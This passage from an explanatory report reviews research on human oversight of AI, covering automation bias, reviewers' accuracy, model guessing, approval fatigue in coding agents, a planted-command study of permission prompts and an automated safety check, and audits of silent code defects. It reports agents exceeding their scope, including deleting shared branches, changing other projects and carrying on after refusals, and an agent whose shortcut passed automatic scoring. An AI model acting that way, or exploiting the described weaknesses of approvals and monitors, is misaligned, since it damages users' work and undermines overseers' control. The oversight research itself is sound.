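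An answer may also contradict itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with those three wrong answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

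Links mainly help the people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people got 37 percent of the answers right if they had opened a link and 24 percent if they had not. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that AI tools supply. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

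### Adopting the answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They tested it in three experiments with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

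In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, and two-thirds could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. People without the assistant got 46 percent of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77 percent, against 65 percent without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when it had given them more wrong answers.

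People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 80 percent of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong, often by giving the same obvious answer. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. The results don't show which people did not check the answer and which checked it badly.

In the third experiment, paying people a bonus for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right helped them reject the assistant's wrong answers. They did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But they still got only 45.5 percent of the puzzles right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64 percent on a puzzle they attempted without it.

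Professionals with relevant training can also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, again GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted serious errors in the other group's. AI-Rx, a health care newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that average scores were 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap there was about 23 points.

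Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least weekly. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output was associated with about 36 percent higher odds.

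These answers rest on memory and on each person's idea of critical thinking. Confidence in AI may reduce thinking, or people may feel confident about AI on simple tasks that need little thought. The survey did not measure whether the AI's work was correct, so its results don't show whether the people who thought less about that work were over-trusting the AI or saving effort sensibly. Some people gave reasons besides trust for thinking less. Of the 319 surveyed, 44 mentioned a lack of time and 58 mentioned obstacles to judging the output, such as not knowing the subject. One person who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team.

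The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are right far more often. But most of these experiments fixed the share of wrong answers in advance, so they measured how people react to wrong answers, not how often people encounter them. Newer models write at least as smoothly, so there is little reason to expect people to react better, though they may have learned from two more years of use.

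### Equal polish, unequal guessing

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can decline or guess in its usual confident style. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts this share at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

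The 59 percent figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra did not answer correctly, so most of its answers may still be right. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, the first answers 59 percent wrongly and the second 4 percent, and both decline the rest. The first model gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about one. About one in five of the first model's answers is therefore wrong, compared with about one in sixty of the second's, even though both answer the same questions correctly and may write equally well.

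The second model leaves its reviewer more work, but the reviewer can see where the gaps are, whereas a guess looks like any other answer. A low guessing rate is not enough on its own, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rates also apply to particular versions and settings and to questions about facts, so they do not show how often the same models make mistakes when summarizing a contract. A firm has to measure that on its own documents.

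### When the reviewer knows less than the system

Reviewers increasingly check work they could not do as well themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts correctly answer about 65 percent of the questions on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model of 2026 correctly answers about 94 percent.

Human review can lower accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting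 fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most involved choosing between set options. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, and human-AI combinations did relatively better on those tasks.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a trial of 50 physicians. All of them diagnosed written cases with their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who could use it gained little. However, the researchers had written the model's prompts carefully, and the cases came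 with the relevant facts already selected, which a doctor has to do with a real patient.

The earlier rule for reviewing finished work assumed that a check raises no false alarms. A reviewer who replaces answers can also spoil good ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers the reviewer puts right, and *s* the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

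(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *s*.

If a model answers 940 of 1,000 questions correctly and a reviewer fixes half of the 60 errors, that adds 30 correct answers. But if the reviewer also changes 5 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones, that removes 47, for a net loss of 17. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer makes fewer than about 3.2 percent of the correct answers wrong. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people departed from the AI's answer 18 percent of the time. The AI was right on 39 percent of those questions, compared with about half of all questions, so people had some sense of where it was weak. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33 percent of the time.

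A manager might conclude from this that nobody should check a superior system. The results only show that a weaker reviewer should not overrule it on opinion alone. The reviewer's disagreement can still be a useful reason to look something up. Suppose an expert who is right 65 percent of the time answers 1,000 four-option questions before seeing the answers of a model that is right 94 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 382 questions:

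| Who is right when they disagree | Questions |
|---|---|
| The model | 329 |
| The expert | 39 |
| Neither | 14 |

If an expert always overruled the model when they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 94 to 65 percent. Looking up the 382 disputed answers in a reliable source would instead let the expert find 53 of the model's 60 errors. The gain would be smaller in practice, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, and some questions have no answer to look up.

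The World Economic Forum article proposes testing oversight by asking whether the person could still do the job without the AI. This test makes more sense for omissions and judgment than for claims that somebody can compare with a record. The article gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and may become less able to notice what is missing from them. The test is too strict for a claim like a boiler's maximum pressure, which a clerk who could never design a boiler can find in a test report.

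The earlier reasons for checking still apply. A single error may do serious harm, and a firm needs its own checks to learn whether a system that scores 94 percent on a benchmark is as accurate on the firm's own questions.

### Reviewing one paragraph

Suppose a hospital manager who is deciding whether to pay for AI training asks an AI tool for a short summary of the evidence, and gets this invented paragraph:

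Training does not protect doctors from AI errors. In a recent trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases. Those who used ChatGPT averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those who worked without it. Hospitals should therefore spend their training money on better software.

The paragraph is clear and specific, and it cites a respectable source. It is better for a reviewer to start with the decision and ask which claims would change it if they were false. A reviewer who reads from top to bottom might start by confirming the number of physicians, which is easy to find and hardly matters.

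| Order | Claim | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One group worked without ChatGPT | The description of the trial's groups | False: both groups could use it, and one received planted errors |
| 2 | Training does not protect doctors | The same description | Unsupported: every physician had the training, so there was no untrained group to compare |
| 3 | The score fell by 14 points | Subtraction, then the trial's results | The two averages differ by 11.6 points |
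| 4 | The averages were 73.3 and 84.9 percent | The trial's results | AI-Rx gives the same figures, but the original paper is better evidence |
| 5 | 44 physicians, 20 hours, six cases | The cited summary | Correct |

A reviewer can make the first two checks by looking once at how the trial worked, and these checks remove the basis for the recommendation. The averages match those reported for the trial. The mistake is in the words "without it", and no alarm or odd phrase draws attention to it.

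The third check is quick but needs some care. AI-Rx also calls the difference a 14-point reduction. The researchers may have calculated that figure after adjusting for differences between physicians or cases, which would make it legitimate but still in need of explanation. The reviewer should look for the figure in the original paper before deleting it. Finding it in a second newsletter would add little evidence, because one newsletter may have copied the other.

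The citation shows only that the tool named a source. The reviewer can open the source to check that it exists and describes this trial, but still has to find the passage that supports each claim, since a source may support one half of a sentence and contradict the other, as this one does. A claim with no supporting passage is uncited, even if a citation appears next to it. If every claim matches the source, the tool has reported it correctly, but the source itself could be wrong, and this one summarizes someone else's research.

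The corrected paragraph could state that trained physicians who received flawed advice scored about 12 points lower than those who received sound advice. This is a reason for the manager to worry about errors in the software, but not to drop the training. To decide whether to drop the training, the manager would need a trial comparing physicians who had taken the course with physicians who had not.

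## Supervising AI agents that act on their own

The hospital manager's reviewer had only a summary to check. An AI agent with the same job might also book and pay for the training before anyone reads its report, so its supervisor has to decide both what to check and when.

For example, a developer who asks a coding agent to delete inactive customer accounts can supervise it in three ways:

| Method | What the developer does | Main weakness |
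|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Reads every command before it runs, and allows or refuses it | There are many requests, and nearly all are harmless |
| Approve a plan and watch | Agrees on which accounts to delete and how, then stops the agent if it strays | The plan omits details, and the log may be hard to follow |
| Audit the result | Checks the database once the agent has finished | The damage may be done, and a wrong result can look right |

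Most people combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about supervising agents, 69 percent interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, and 52 percent checked the result afterwards. Half set limits in advance, such as directories the agent could not touch, and 40 percent let agents run with little monitoring. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the same person may supervise differently from one day to the next. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some software, planned to test that it worked and ship it without reading the code.

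### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions that permission requests should catch. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

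Both commands were reasonable attempts to do what the user had asked. To catch the problem, the user would have had to compare the command with what they meant, which few people do for every request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

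Some people escape this approval fatigue by turning off the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear (a few cases involved both). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it does not show how often approval works.

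Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users have stopped reading them. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to plant a request that everybody should refuse.

### The planted-command study

For a coding study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

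Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Early in a session about 17 percent refused, but after 50 or more requests only about 5 percent did. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check in which an AI model reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of them (89 percent), however long the session had lasted. The published totals imply this breakdown:

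| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the automated check alone.

The study has several limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. The testers who got through 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

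The 89 percent figure may also be too high for less obvious mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems, though the testers' results suggest that such review is uncommon.

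Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safer. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

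People can do much better than 13.6 percent under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published totals, people who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of these seven. They had only 18 plain-language requests to read, and more than a third deserved refusal. Anthropic's testers were looking at technical commands, only one of which was planted, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

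Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked, people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why people with rules approved more unwanted actions.

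### Approving a plan and watching

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions, according to Anthropic. This shows that many people make a real decision about a plan. It doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

A plan also describes the agent's work in terms that the user can judge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. A user who approves a plan therefore makes one decision about the goal instead of ten about commands they may not understand.

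The agent may still do something the plan did not cover. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. It is often useful for an agent to try another route after a refusal, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach rather than one command.

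The user has to keep watching to notice such changes, and many do not. In the same survey, 42 percent said they sometimes skipped or only partly read the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. Some developers also delegate part of the watching. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer describes assigning other agents to detect when an agent gets stuck, and others use checks that run automatically at set points. These can save the developer from reading about routine problems, but somebody still has to decide what the checks should look for.

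### Over-trust or a better strategy?

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

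Anthropic argues that the two changes together show a better strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. Automatic approval alone might suggest growing over-trust. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and some of its internal figures fit it. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while employees' interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the product was improving over the same months, which may also explain these figures.

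The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it seems. People who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if people stopped the agent less often overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

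Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting.

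Whether these users trust the agent too much depends on how many harmful actions it attempts and how many of those the users stop, and the usage data include neither. But the planted-command study suggests that they may lose little by giving up manual approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $1,000 if it ran, and that each approval takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, each approval saves an average of about 14 cents, less than it costs. After 50 requests, at a catch rate of 5 percent, it saves only 5 cents.

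As with the customs tool, removing a poor check leaves the risk in place, which here is about a dollar per command. Turning off approvals is better only if the developer also limits what the agent can damage, uses an effective automated check, or watches well enough to catch more than the approvals did. If a dangerous command would cost $10,000, even an approval step that catches 5 percent of them would be worth 50 cents per command, twice its cost.

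A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a considered preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's habit as permission.

### Auditing the result

Checking finished work avoids the stream of requests, but reviewers can miss silent defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and code that passed the tests but had a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

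Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had usually checked something. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a useful check of this kind:

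| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They resolved the other two defects by other means, such as reading the code. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, occurred where people checked only in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants produced the evidence they needed but did not realize what it meant. Telling these people to check more often would probably have helped less than telling them what to check.

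Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, but the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

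After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 28 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspicion, since one participant concluded that the tasks might contain a trap.

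A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are very small, and the 11 results come from only six people. Success rates also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, although the gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Overall, participants resolved about as many silent defects after a visible failure (40 percent) as before one (39 percent). If the effect is real, supervisors of reliable agents may often miss defects, because most of their checks follow a success.

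The experiment probably gives a poor estimate of how often people catch errors at work. The tasks were short, two-thirds of them contained planted errors, and some participants said they made less effort because nothing important was at stake. The more useful result is that people could be active and confident and still be wrong.

### What a supervisor needs

An agent can also reach the right answer by the wrong method, which an audit of the output alone would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent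 them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic scoring. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could quickly check the analysis by plotting the movements of the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, but this would miss some mistakes. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs still alternate on the plot, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

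Passi and Singh identify four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor must know what the agent can do and how it fails, see its steps as well as its output, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. A scientist could miss the shifted labels if they watched every step but didn't know that the two languages count differently, or if they knew this but saw only the finished plot.

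Supervisors may be able to see everything agents do but not have time to review it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

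Passi and Singh argue that the makers of agents concentrate on ways to intervene, such as stop buttons and approval requests, and neglect the knowledge and observation that people need to use these controls well. They want makers and employers to share responsibility for oversight, because users who lack that knowledge or cannot observe the agent may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The laboratory cases support this argument by showing how such failures can escape notice. But they come from scientists who were deliberately testing agents and had time to study the records, so they do not show how often ordinary users face the same problem.

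### How many agents one person can supervise

The time that each agent needs also limits how many a person can supervise. Researchers who study teams of robots call this limit fan-out. If an agent can run unattended for *R* minutes and then needs *A* minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to *R*/*A* other agents while it runs. Including the agent itself, the maximum is

*R* / *A* + 1.

If each agent can run for 30 minutes on its own and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise up to seven agents. The limit falls to four if each agent needs 10 minutes of attention.

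These limits assume that the supervisor never takes a break and that the agents need attention one at a time. They also leave out the time it takes to remember what each agent was doing. If remembering adds 2 minutes to the 5 minutes of attention, the limit falls from seven agents to five. When two agents need help at once, one has to wait or carry on without help.

The formula can also make poor supervision look efficient. A person who cuts attention from 5 minutes to 2 can keep 16 agents running, but may catch fewer of their mistakes. Times from Dissanayake and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the agents ran for 30 minutes, a supervisor could handle six by spending 5.8 minutes on each, the average when people missed the defect, but only three by spending 10.8 minutes, the average when people found it. To work out how many agents its staff can supervise, a company should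 therefore set the catch rate it needs before it measures the attention time.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analyzed a week of use of OpenAI's agent Codex in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one agent running at a time, and most of the others peaked at two. Within OpenAI, only 11 percent of users stayed at one, and 29 percent ran five or more at some point. These figures count agents running at the same time and do not measure how closely anyone supervised them.

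Short tasks may partly explain the low numbers. In Anthropic's February data, the typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. If each turn needs a minute of attention, the formula gives a limit of 1.75 agents, so a person has time for only one.

Better displays may raise the limit by reducing the attention each agent needs. In the *ParallelPilot* (2026) experiment, people with a tool for coordinating and monitoring coding agents used an average of 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than without it, and completed more work. They also expected to be comfortable supervising more agents in future. That expectation needs checking against the errors they catch, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also comfortable with code that was wrong.

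## Improving the checks and measuring whether they work

An employer who wants supervisors to catch more errors can change what they see, what they practice or how often they have to decide. The usual remedies all have a cost:

| Remedy | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The person forms an opinion that the AI has not influenced | Extra time, and more good answers rejected |
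| Showing uncertainty | The person looks harder at doubtful answers | Misleads if the AI's confidence does not match its errors |
| Failures in training | The person learns how the system goes wrong | Training time, and under-trust if failures are unrealistically common |
| Periods of manual work | The person keeps the skill and knows the process | Slower work |
| Automated tests | Software checks every item in the same way | Somebody has to write them, and people may take a pass as proof |
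| Fewer, larger decisions | The person concentrates on choices they can judge | Details go unreviewed |

### Judging first

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to start from it. Designers can counter this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors used this technique before AI, for example by making themselves name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

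*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. Some immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation from a simulated AI, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

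| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

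Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions, probably because people also rejected some good suggestions. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forcing. That 5-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and people react the same way to other tools, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about one question in five. With a more reliable tool, an employer would do better to require a first judgment only on items where the tool is especially likely to be wrong.

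Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the forcing designs raised the share who got both the ingredient and the best replacement right when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

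Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the methods with a positive influence. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on AI-written plans. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing customer reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if an important step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

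According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the reduction was significant only compared with the "what if" questions, not compared with having no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions had 55 percent lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than people who had no questions. The two analyses conflict, so the study is not good evidence that the questions helped. In separate interviews, the questions did get people to look at plan steps and source documents they had skipped, but people can look at these and still miss an error.

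An interface could also make people stop and think only when they are likely to be careless. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people consider the AI's advice closely when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. But when trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not make people more willing to accept good advice. The method also requires tracking how much people trust the system from moment to moment, which few workplaces do.

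### Showing uncertainty

Showing people how confident an AI is may not help them decide which answers to doubt. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw a confidence figure whenever the simulated AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists showing uncertainty as having no effect.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of changing an AI's advice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. One version of the advice added a disclaimer, one highlighted uncertain parts, and one left the final answer implicit. All three reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, meaning following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some cases people became more confident after making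 the wrong choice. Everyone had answered each question before seeing the advice, so answering first did not solve the problem either.

A warning does not make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In a boiler manual, for example, a link to the right page of the test report would meet this condition, but a paragraph explaining why 5 bar is a sensible pressure would not.

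An employer can also use a tool's uncertainty to decide which items people review. Suppose the customs tool from the earlier examples processes 1,000 declarations, 20 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 15 of the errors are among those 100, a reviewer who checks only the marked declarations has a chance to catch three-quarters of the errors in a tenth of the time. But the employer has to measure how well the marks match the errors and keep checking some unmarked declarations, because otherwise nobody will look for the other five.

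### Practice with failures

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, all 24 participants were told that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, but those who had also seen wrong diagnoses in training checked its diagnoses more. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

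The experiment was too small to show reliably how many wrong decisions the training prevented. It also provides little evidence about errors that trigger no advice, because participants practiced doubting a diagnosis rather than noticing when one was missing.

This remedy is easy to copy. A firm can keep a file of its AI tool's real mistakes and have new reviewers look for them in otherwise ordinary documents. Trainers have to include far more errors than normal work contains, or the exercise would take weeks. Afterwards, they should tell reviewers the true error rate so that reviewers don't end up distrusting everything. The firm should also replace the file after a major update, when the tool may start making different mistakes.

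### Doing some of the work by hand

Returning a task to a person at intervals gives them practice and up-to-date knowledge of the process. The best test remains the 1996 flight simulation, in which ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people detect later failures. The experiment was too short to show whether employers should schedule manual work daily or monthly. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, mainly to prevent skill loss.

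The time that manual practice adds depends on how much time the automation saves. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to review an AI-written report and two hours to write one, reviewing 20 reports takes 400 minutes. Writing one of the 20 by hand raises the total to 500 minutes, or 25 percent more. This practice can also help find errors. If the AI writes the same report and the analyst sees its version only afterwards, differences between the two may reveal errors or omissions that an ordinary review would miss.

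Manual work can add its own errors, especially if the person is out of practice. It is safer during quiet periods and on tasks where somebody can correct a mistake.

### Tests and fewer decisions

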